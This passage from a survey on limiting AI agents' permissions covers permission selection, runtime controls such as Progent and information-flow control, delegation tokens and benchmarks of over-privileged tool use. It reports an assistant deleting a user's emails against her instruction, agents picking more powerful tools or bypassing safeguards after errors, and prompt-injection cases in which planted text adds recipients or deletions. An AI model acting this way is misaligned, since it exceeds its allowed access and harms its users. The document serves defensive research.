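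Models do better when they choose from a list of permission sets. Xu gave six frontier models a task and several permission sets that were each sufficient for it, and asked for the one granting the least additional access. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal set, meaning no other sufficient set allowed only part of what it allowed. Xu deliberately left out insufficient sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model's choice would block the task. Writing a policy from scratch, as AuthBench requires, is probably harder.

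Agents also choose how much of their access to use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Training may help when an agent passes access to a sub-agent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an agent delegating the analysis of satellite images. The untrained model gave its sub-agent the whole image folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it two images, a data file and one tool, and the task still succeeded. A similarly trained model might give the finance manager's reviewer only the draft and the records it is based on, although one case study can't show how often such narrow access would make a review fail.

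### The cost of a missing permission

Missing permissions have received less attention than excess ones. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems, and recommend measuring false denials and the burden on users alongside prevented attacks. Of the studies above, Noyan's and AuthBench measure both missing and excess permissions against labels of what tasks need. Zhu and colleagues measure both for the language models they tested. MiniScope's permissions cover every planned call by design, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often real tasks fail because the plan was incomplete.

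An agent that lacks a permission may still complete its task by finding another way or asking for help. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on the same benchmark under increasingly strict security policies that limited credentials, network access and writing to files. The effect on performance and cost varied by model. The share of tasks missing a permission is therefore only a rough guide to the work a company would lose, and the loss could change when it switches models.

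Too little access is also easier to notice than too much. The finance manager finds out that the assistant lacks a permission as soon as it stops, and she or an administrator can correct it. Excess access can remain for months without affecting anybody's work. This is a reason to start narrow for high-risk permissions, as Noyan recommends, but it also means user complaints will push a company's settings towards broader access.

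### When the plan changes midway

Permissions computed in advance cover only what the original plan or request called for. If the assistant opens the ledger and finds that half the figures are in a database nobody mentioned, it would have to stop under Noyan's system as tested, because the permissions stay fixed once the task begins.

MiniScope reruns its solver whenever the plan changes. The solver keeps the scopes the user has already granted and makes the addition with the lowest total weight, which can leave the agent with more access than a fresh calculation would give it. In the worked case, suppose the assistant at first plans only to list files. The solver selects the metadata scope, which has a weight of 4. When the assistant later needs to read and save files, the solver adds read-only and create, bringing the total to 20. A fresh calculation would select only those two, for a total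 of 16. If the manager had approved metadata for the session, the assistant could still rename files.

Choosing the narrowest scope at each step seems rarely to give an agent more access than the whole task needs, at least with Google's scopes. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google interface. Taking the narrowest option at each step led to the smallest possible set of scopes for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Even the worst choice at each step exceeded that set in only 5.5%. This supports widening access step by step, as MCP allows, if the agent requests only what the current step needs. Xu cautions that the result reflects how Google designs its scopes and may not hold elsewhere.

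Zhou and Zhang suggest a separate stage for exploration, since an agent may need less access to choose a plan than to carry it out. The assistant could first see only file names, then propose a plan and request access to the files it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*, by Parkinson and colleagues, adds that a more consequential change in access should be harder to make. By that standard, the assistant could open one more ledger almost automatically but would need the manager's approval to add a recipient.

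Widening an agent's access still leaves it with permissions from steps it has finished. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a system that grants coding agents extra access for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. A contract written beforehand lists what the agent may request. In the paper's example, an agent changing a timeout setting can open a second source file if the change extends to that file, but cannot open a plausible-looking note outside the task. The contract covers only changes that its author anticipated, so if it left out the database, the assistant would be as stuck as under Noyan's system.

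### When the request is ambiguous or manipulated

"Send it to the auditor" is ambiguous if the company has two auditors. A classifier or solver may issue a credential without detecting the ambiguity, since both readings need the same permission to send mail. PAuth, the system from Sharma and colleagues that authorises only the specific operations a task implies, has to determine which auditor is meant. Its evaluation in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) includes vague requests to check that PAuth blocks the resulting calls, and in these cases blocking means asking the user. A precise limit therefore requires an extra question whenever the request leaves something open. (The evaluation's benchmark is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the one by Yan and colleagues.)

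Manipulation is harder to handle. Noyan's classifier has some protection because it reads the request before the agent opens any files. An instruction planted in a supplier's invoice cannot expand the credentials already issued, although the assistant could still follow it using its permission to send external mail. The protection fails if the planted text enters the request itself, for instance when the manager pastes in the invoice. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access in that case. All of his test requests were legitimate, so the rates of excess and missing permissions under attack remain unknown.

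MiniScope treats the agent's plan as untrusted and relies on the user to notice unexpected additions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has permission to read mail and is asked to reply to a message, which also contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which requires a broader scope, and the user sees a request to send and delete messages. She expects only the sending, so she has to notice the deletion and refuse the request. The invoice's extra recipient would not trigger a prompt if she had already allowed the assistant to send mail for the session.

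### When the scopes are too coarse

However well permissions are chosen, an agent's access can't be narrower than the data holder's options allow. For example, an agent that reads private issues through GitHub's OAuth scopes needs `repo`, because no narrower scope allows it.

Even with a detailed permission catalogue, a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, two or more minimal sets each allowed something that the others did not. For example, reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, requires either a scope with 286 methods, 144 of which can change something, or a read-only scope with 565 methods, 61 of which Xu counts as making changes. MiniScope's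 cost function would select the first because it has fewer methods, but a company that worries more about damage than disclosure might well prefer the second.

Official risk ratings often don't distinguish between such options. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions that both allow an application to list and create grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. Reviewing them is reasonable for an administrator setting up a connector, but would be a lot to ask of the finance manager each time she wants a report.

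Xu also suggests that vendors add intermediate permissions, which would remove many of these conflicts. Noyan similarly proposes splitting the permission to read databases by how sensitive the data is. That permission accounted for a quarter of the classifier's unneeded grants at his recommended setting, because it covers harmless and sensitive data alike. Until data holders offer narrower permissions, a deployer can add its own limits on files or recipients by checking individual calls outside the model.

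One of Noyan's smaller experiments supports this approach. He replaced the classifier with a fixed list of allowed cases for decisions about external mail. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%. No other change he tried reduced both errors. However, the set-up was hypothetical and used 100 synthetic tasks, and 18% is still well above his limit of 10%. For the quarterly report, a company might benefit more from a short list of approved auditors than from a better model for reading the manager's request.

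## What holds an agent to its limits while it runs?

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." The assistant trashed or archived hundreds of messages without asking. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she repeatedly told it to stop but couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes. Fortune (2026) dates the episode to February.

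Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses earlier parts of a long conversation to make room, and that this lost the instruction. This is her own explanation, not an independent finding. The assistant later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer is weak evidence of whether the instruction was still in the model's context when it deleted the mail.

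Afterwards, the assistant wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in this file survives compaction, unlike an instruction given only in the chat. This makes the rule harder to lose, but Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in such files depends on the model following it, so later text can override the guidance.

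An enforced limit works regardless of what is in the model's memory. Yue's task only required reading, so with a read-only credential the mail service would have rejected every deletion. Readers also told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. That response doesn't depend on the model's memory either, but it helps only users who know about it.

The check also needs protection from the agent. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants they tested ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could also bypass the checks.

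Developers enforce limits in several places, and each place reveals different information about an action. To compare them, suppose the supplier's invoice includes a request to send a copy of the finance manager's quarterly report to a second address. The assistant tries to send the copy, although the manager has allowed it to send messages only to the auditor.

### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a program between the agent and its tools. The program compares the name and arguments of every tool call with a list of rules. In Progent's grammar, a policy for the quarterly report might look like this:

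```
allow  read_file  when { path match "records/2026-Q3/.*" }
forbid read_file  when { path match ".*payroll.*" },
       fallback request user inspection
allow  save_file  when { path match "drafts/.*" }
allow  send_email when { to == "auditor@example.com" }
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first. If the assistant tries to open a payroll file stored among the quarter's records, the manager decides whether to allow it. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so it blocks the copy to the second address and returns an error message with an instruction to continue the original task. The assistant can then send the report to the auditor.

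Writing a policy for every request would take too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. The model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. Since a planted instruction could influence these proposals, Progent compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

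A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. Suppose the first policy allowed mail to any address because the manager hadn't given one. Once the assistant finds the auditor in the staff directory, Progent can restrict mail to that address without asking. If the invoice then leads the model to propose adding the second address, the solver detects an expansion, which needs approval. Replacing the auditor's address with the second one would also count as an expansion, even though the number of permitted recipients stays the same.

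Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy changes needed the reviewer's decision.

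Checking arguments explains part of this result. Another defence in the comparison had a model choose the necessary tools in advance and removed the rest. It stopped fewer attacks and prevented more tasks from being completed, because it could only allow or block a whole tool. For the quarterly report, this defence would either let the assistant write to anyone or stop it from writing to the auditor.

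The benefit also depends on the agent's model. Without protection, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. Progent therefore prevented most of the successful attacks, but the drop in percentage points was far smaller than with GPT-4o.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because its automatic updates rely on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver deals with much of the second problem, but only if somebody refuses the bad expansions, so a company that approves them all automatically still has the problem.

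Progent can't detect misuse that stays within the rules. The policy above doesn't restrict the text of the message to the auditor, so false figures from an invoice could still end up in the report. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that steer the agent's choice among permitted options, such as which supplier to recommend. When Progent is installed as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, it misses tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent's code.

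### Confining the tool server

A rule on tool calls controls what the agent can request, but not what the tool's code does next. The drive server might receive a permitted request to read a ledger and also upload it elsewhere. Bühler and colleagues, cited by Surapani and colleagues, found that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machine.

AgentBound, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, confines the server's process. Confinement generally means that the operating system or a similar layer limits which files a program may open and which network addresses it may contact. If a company let the drive server contact only the drive, the hidden upload would fail even though the agent's call looked normal.

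Confinement would probably not stop the copy to the second address. The mail server has to contact the company's mail provider to send mail to the auditor, and a message to anyone else takes the same route. From outside the process, the two messages look almost identical. A company also cannot confine a remote server that another firm runs.

Agents that work in a browser need a different checkpoint because they may click a "send" button instead of calling a mail tool with a named recipient. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the browser's requests to websites. The hard part is translating a rule such as "write only to the auditor" into conditions on those requests.

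### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that holds a token can leak it, or use it without going through the tool that Progent monitors. An intermediary prevents both by storing the token where the agent can't access it and making requests on the agent's behalf.

How well the intermediary protects the user depends on what it checks each request against. MiniScope checks only against the granted scopes, so the copy to the second address passes if the manager has granted permission to send mail. SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials, verifies the approval and carries out only the matching operation. If the description includes the recipient, the custodian refuses to send the copy because the manager approved only a message to the auditor.

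The more precise check requires more approvals, since each different message needs its own. It also depends on the manager noticing what the description contains. Whichever check it uses, the intermediary becomes a valuable target, because one break-in could expose the credentials of many agents.

### Controlling where data may go

Information-flow control labels data and restricts what the agent may do with it based on those labels. FIDES, a 2025 system by Costa and colleagues, uses confidentiality labels, which limit who may receive the data, and integrity labels, which record whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the agent derives from labelled data inherits the labels.

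A rule based on either label could block the copy to the second address. That address comes from a supplier's invoice, so it has a low integrity label, and a rule could require every recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The report draws on the company's records, so it is labelled confidential, and a rule could allow only one outsider, the auditor, to receive it. Without that exception, the system would block the auditor's copy too.

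CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, also 2025) works out the steps of the task, and how data moves between them, from the user's request alone. Material the agent reads later can fill in values but can't add steps. If the manager's request yields the steps "read the records, draft the report, send it to the auditor", the invoice can't add another message.

This protection has drawbacks. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires developers to change the agent's internal design and affects how well the agent completes tasks, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources beforehand. Ten years of email is much harder to label than a payroll folder, because one message may contain both a lunch invitation and a customer's bank details.

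Some systems combine approaches. ToolFence, for example, applies rules to tool calls and checks where sensitive arguments came from, so it could reject the second address because that address came from the invoice. The table compares how each approach would handle the copy and two other failures, assuming the approach works as designed.

| Control | Copy of the report to a second address | Hidden upload by the drive server's own code | Payroll figures in the message to the auditor |
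|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | Blocks it | Misses it | Misses it, unless a rule stopped the agent reading them |
| Confinement of the server | Misses it | Blocks it | Misses it |
| Credential intermediary | Blocks it if the approval names the recipient | Misses it | Misses it, unless the approval covers the exact text |
| Information-flow control | Blocks it | Misses it if the server's code is outside the tracking | Blocks it if the labels exclude the auditor |

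A company that handles sensitive records would therefore want both rules on calls and confinement, at least for servers it runs itself. Information-flow control helps most when an agent has to combine private data with outside text, but labelling also takes the most work in those cases.

### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

All these controls leave the agent some choice. If the policy permits both a tool that edits one record and a tool that edits the whole database, the agent may use either. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which one it picks.

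Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including business, healthcare and coding. In each, the agent has six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more power than necessary. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and logs it, or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the validation and the log.

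The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would work. The agent has up to five turns. Let p(t) be the privilege of tool t, and let Uᵢ be the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't ruled out by step i. Choosing tool h counts as over-privileged if Uᵢ contains a tool l with p(l) < p(h). An agent therefore fails if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

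Failure rates differed widely among the eleven models. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool failures had a large effect even on the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it chose one after an ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

The models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safeguard than to affect people or systems beyond what the task required. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer actions that remove an obstacle. The effect of the errors fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

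General safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it evidently doesn't teach the model to carry out legitimate ones with fewer privileges. One method cut a Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate benchmark, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. The failure rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a smaller model that reasons before it acts, with little loss on tests of general ability. However, the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the results may overstate the benefit elsewhere. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* trained a model mainly on other tasks and found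 almost no change on ToolPrivBench, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Adding an instruction to use minimal privilege lowered the rate to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one.

### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

A model may choose the wrong tool because nobody has told it which one is more powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October by running eight models on all 544 scenarios with a note added to each tool's description. The note gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The personnel-system tools scored 3 or 4, for example, and the direct database tool scored 8.

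In other runs, the agent was told to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, either with or without the notes. Nothing forced the agent to comply. In the table, "too early" is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one, and "safe" is the share it completed without using any powerful tool.

| Model | Too early: no help | Notes | Instruction | Both | Safe: no help | Both |
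|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
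| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The notes reduced early use of powerful tools on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely used them early anyway. The content of the notes mattered, because when the researchers added each tool's typical response time in the same format, no model improved significantly and two got significantly worse. In a smaller test on two models, the notes kept most of their effect even when 30% of the costs were random.

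However, the notes alone often only delayed the switch to a powerful tool. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without help, it tried an ordinary tool, got the error and switched to a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools once each before switching to the same powerful tool, and the benchmark no longer counts that switch as a failure. With the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked. Across all its scenarios, the model used a powerful tool at some point in 77.2% of cases without help, 73.0% with the notes and 39.3% with both.

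The test favours the instruction, which tells the agent to retry, because a retry always succeeds in these scenarios. Real services can stay down for hours, and then an agent has to choose between using a more powerful tool and leaving the task unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help. A manager might well prefer that to an agent that writes straight to the database, though ToolPrivBench counts it as an incomplete task. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist, so part of its apparent improvement came from failing to finish tasks.

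The results support adding notes as an easy extra measure, but not relaxing the controls outside the model. Even with the best combination, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of scenarios without a powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues also warn that attackers can tamper with tool descriptions, so the notes have to come from a source the agent's input can't change. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the notes, but the Claude model they tested was the older Sonnet 4.6.

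### Making privilege part of the plan

A fixed note on a tool's power leaves out what else the agent can already do. Permission to send mail is more dangerous in an assistant that has read confidential files than in one that has read nothing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, by three of the same researchers, proposes a cost that changes with the agent's situation.

Under this proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of access. It can get more within bounds its owner has set, but the extra access expires. Each temporary grant draws on a budget that refills gradually. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions, receives figures for how much of the budget each option would use and how much any unused access is using, so it can choose an option that uses less or give access back. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the limits, whatever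 the planner does.

The cost depends partly on power. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If Π is the set of these properties that the agent has acquired during the session, and Pᵢ is a forbidden set, the proposal defines

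φ(Π) = maxᵢ |Pᵢ ∩ Π| / |Pᵢ| and s(Π) = 1 / (1 − φ(Π)).

The multiplier s raises the charge for access as the agent approaches the limit. When the finance manager's assistant opens the company's records, it has one of the three properties, so s = 1.5. When it reads a supplier's invoice, it has two, and s = 3. Permission to send mail would give it all three, so the system refuses that permission outright. Closing the invoice doesn't change this, because the agent keeps both properties until the session ends and its context has been discarded.

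This rule would stop the copy to the second address, but it would also stop the message to the auditor. The manager would have to send the report herself, or keep suppliers' documents out of the assistant's session. That restriction may be sensible for financial records, but many tasks people want agents to do combine private data, outside text and communication.

The proposal draws on earlier systems that charged employees for risky access and relied on them to save their budgets, partly because running out might lead to an audit. That threat doesn't deter an agent, so the budget has to be a hard limit and the planner needs some other reason to economise. The paper leaves open how well this would work. The October experiment tested only visible costs, without budgets, expiry or enforcement, and its results suggest that many planners would try the lower-cost options first and then use the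 higher-cost one anyway.

### Good behaviour and remaining access

Yue's assistant behaved well on her test inbox for weeks, even though nothing outside the model would have stopped it from deleting mail. Most experiments measure what an agent does rather than what its controls would let it do.

A test that measures attack success rate records a success for the defence whenever the agent ignores a planted instruction, even if the defence would have let the harmful call through. A different instruction or model might produce that call. *Ajar* (2026) therefore tests a defence on calls that the agent never made. It generates candidate calls for the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo, presents each one to the defence, and compares the decision with a label that records whether the call should be allowed. *Ajar* uses the term "over-privilege leakage" for calls that the defence permits but should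 block.

In the report example, *Ajar*'s method would test whether the assistant is allowed to write to the second address, open the payroll folder or delete last year's records, even if it only ever wrote to the auditor. A control that decides by tool name alone would have to treat the auditor and the second address alike. According to *Ajar*, defences with similar attack success and task-completion rates differ in this leakage.

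Progent's evaluation on AgentDojo allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, because agents use them to gather information. The 1.0% attack success rate is good evidence that Progent blocked the attacks in the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much unneeded information the agents could still have read.

Behaviour tests are still useful, since a model that rarely misuses its access is safer than one that often tries to. GrantBox, for instance, measures how agents misuse privileges under attack. But when an outside control blocks an action, that shouldn't count as good judgement by the agent. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which tests whether agents keep track of changing permissions, therefore records the action an agent proposes separately from the effect that gets past the gateway. If the gateway blocked every forbidden action an agent proposed, the agent would cause no harm in that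 test, but it would be dangerous if connected to a service without a gateway.

Both kinds of measurement also apply only to the settings tested. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures authority for each operating configuration rather than for each product, because the limits on an agent such as Codex can differ fundamentally between its approval modes. A company that tests Codex with user approval and then lets its developers switch to Full Access has to test it again.

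## How do agents get data that another organisation holds?

A company can set rules for its own agent's tool calls, but other firms may store its files, analyse its figures and receive its reports. Each of those firms decides for itself whether to grant access, usually based on a token and without seeing the conversation that led to the request.

### Where the report crosses a boundary

Suppose the finance manager's assistant sends figures from the company's records to a hosted analysis service, and an outside firm runs the agent that reviews the draft. Producing the quarterly report then requires four separate permissions.

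| Step | What somebody has to permit | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | Opening these files on the manager's behalf | The cloud drive |
| Analysing the figures | Disclosing them to this service | The company |
| Reviewing the draft | Sharing it with the outside firm's agent | The company, and the drive if the reviewer opens records there |
| Mailing the report | Releasing this text to this auditor | The company, and the mail service if it can check recipients |

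After the drive delivers a ledger, it can't detect whether the assistant uploads the file elsewhere. The company itself has to control what is disclosed to the analysis service, and that service may change after the company has approved it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool that starts forwarding data to another firm makes a new disclosure, even if its name and inputs stay the same. They suggest "effect contracts", which describe what data a tool may send and to whom, so that a check outside the model can compare them with the company's policy. Somebody has to keep each contract accurate, because the check would miss any forwarding that the contract omits.

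At the review step, the assistant might ask the reviewer whether the draft is approved for external release and accept only "yes" or "no". Such a short answer leaves little room for planted instructions, but one "yes" could still send confidential figures out of the company. Zhou and Zhang argue that the answer should count only if somebody with the right to do so has authorised the reviewer to approve releases, not just to read the draft.

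Mailing the report is the only step that nobody can undo by deleting a draft or correcting a file. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses external email as an example of an irreversible task that needs stricter limits than drafting. The timing of the check also matters, because the earlier decision no longer covers the message if the manager withdraws her approval or the auditor's contact details change while the message is queued.

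### A token that names the user and the agent

If the assistant's token names only the manager, the drive can't distinguish her requests from the assistant's. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange published in 2020, offers an alternative. The assistant sends an authorisation server one token that represents the manager and another that represents itself. The server returns a new token that names both, with contents such as these:

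```
{
  "iss":   "https://auth.drive.example",
  "aud":   "https://files.drive.example",
  "sub":   "finance-manager",
  "act":   { "sub": "report-assistant" },
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp":   1791374400
}
```

The outer `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` is the agent. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, the permitted scope and the expiry time, here noon UTC on 7 October 2026. Because the token identifies both the manager and her assistant, the drive can let her open the payroll folder but refuse the assistant, and record which of them opened a ledger. RFC 8693 also allows a token that names only the manager, which it calls impersonation, so a product can follow the standard and still hide the agent.

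When the assistant passes work to the reviewer, another exchange can record the chain:

```
"act": { "sub": "review-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" } }
```

The outermost name is the current agent. Under the standard, a service must base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. Investigators can use the chain to work out what happened, but the drive isn't supposed to refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled the task earlier. The standard also lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one.

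### Tokens for one recipient

The `aud` field binds the token to one recipient. RFC 8707 (2020) lets the client specify which service it will use the token with, so that the authorisation server can fill in this field when the client requests a token. MCP relies on the same mechanism when it requires servers to reject tokens meant for other services.

If a dishonest employee at the analysis service tries to use a token received from the assistant to access the drive, the drive should reject it, because the token names the analysis service. Even for legitimate work, the service needs its own token for the drive if it has to fetch a ledger itself, and the drive's authorisation server can refuse to issue one.

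A thief can still use a stolen token at the recipient it is bound to. Other OAuth extensions reduce this risk by tying the token to a cryptographic key, so the thief would also need the assistant's key.

### When the employer approves the connection

An authorisation server will exchange a token only if it trusts the token's issuer. The drive's server does not trust the company's login system unless the two firms have arranged this. Otherwise, each employee typically connects her assistant to each service through a consent screen, and her employer may not know about it.

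The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant moves approval of the connection to the employer's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to work applications. Okta, which sells identity software, promotes the grant as Cross App Access.

1. The manager logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant returns this statement to the identity provider and asks to connect to the drive with particular scopes.
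3. The identity provider checks whether the company allows this assistant to use the drive for this employee. If so, it issues a short-lived signed assertion addressed to the drive's authorisation server.
4. The assistant presents the assertion to that server, which verifies it and issues an access token under its own rules.

The manager sees no consent screen for the drive. Her company's administrators can manage all such connections in one place, and the drive can still refuse access or grant less than requested.

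This arrangement suits services that already accept the company's identity provider, but it doesn't help when the manager wants her assistant to use a personal shopping account. It also replaces the employee's consent with the employer's, which is reasonable for company ledgers but less so for a work mailbox that contains private messages. The employer can approve access only as precisely as the scopes allow.

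RFC 8693 and RFC 8707 are finished standards, but the identity assertion grant was still a draft at the end of 2025. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted it that year, and MCP has offered it as an optional extension since November 2025. A company that plans to use the grant should check that its identity provider, its agents and the data holder support the same version.

### Passing on less than the agent holds

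An agent that delegates work should pass on no more authority than it has, and usually less. If A₀ is the manager's authority, A₁ the assistant's and A₂ the reviewer's, then

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

Surapani and colleagues treat this shrinking as a property of well-formed systems. They add that an agent may split work among several others or receive authority from more than one source, so delegation often isn't a simple chain.

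An authorisation server can enforce the rule by issuing a narrower token at every step, but then the agent has to contact the server each time. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the agent narrow its own token. *CAPMAS*, the system that matches requests to tools by meaning, combines its selection with tokens of this kind. The drive starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and each restriction cᵢ changes the signature:

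s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The token contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the latest signature.

Suppose the assistant's token has the restrictions c₁ = "read only" and c₂ = "records from the third quarter", with the signature s₂. Before passing it to the reviewer, the assistant adds c₃ = "sales ledger only" and calculates s₃. The reviewer could add a fourth restriction in the same way, but it couldn't remove c₃, because a token with only c₁ and c₂ needs the signature s₂, which the reviewer has never received and can't calculate from s₃. The drive holds K, so it can recalculate the chain and check that the request meets every restriction.

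Anyone who verifies a macaroon needs its secret key, which is awkward when several organisations have to check the same token. Some later designs instead use public-key signatures, which anyone can verify without being able to issue new tokens. In both designs, the receiving service must be able to check any restriction added to the token. For example, adding "only to the auditor" to a mail token has no useful effect if the mail service can't check recipients.

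Zhou and Zhang express this requirement for the whole path from policy to action. Let P be the policy that the user approved, and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. Let ℰ(M(P)) be everything those controls allow, and let α translate these effects into the policy's own terms. The restrictions survive only if

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. A general "send mail" token fails this condition if the manager permitted only one message to the auditor, even when every signature is valid.

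Narrowing each token also doesn't limit what several agents do in total. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but the user may end up with two items. Retrying an order can also lead to a duplicate purchase if the first order succeeded but its confirmation was lost.

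Conventional systems use a shared record to prevent conflicting and duplicate purchases. An agent reserves an item before buying it, so no other agent can buy the same one. Every retry uses the same identifier, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. But if an AI agent changes its plan after a failure, for example by splitting the order or switching to another tool, the shop may not recognise the new request as a retry.

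### How agents identify each other

When the company's assistant sends a draft to the outside firm's reviewing agent, each side needs to identify the other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different organisations exchange tasks. The reviewer's firm publishes an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's address, its skills and the kinds of authentication it accepts. The assistant reads the card, obtains a suitable credential outside the protocol, for example through OAuth, and attaches it to each request. If the reviewer needs further access during the task, it can pause and request authorisation.

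A firm may also sign its agent card. The signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent behaves as the card describes.

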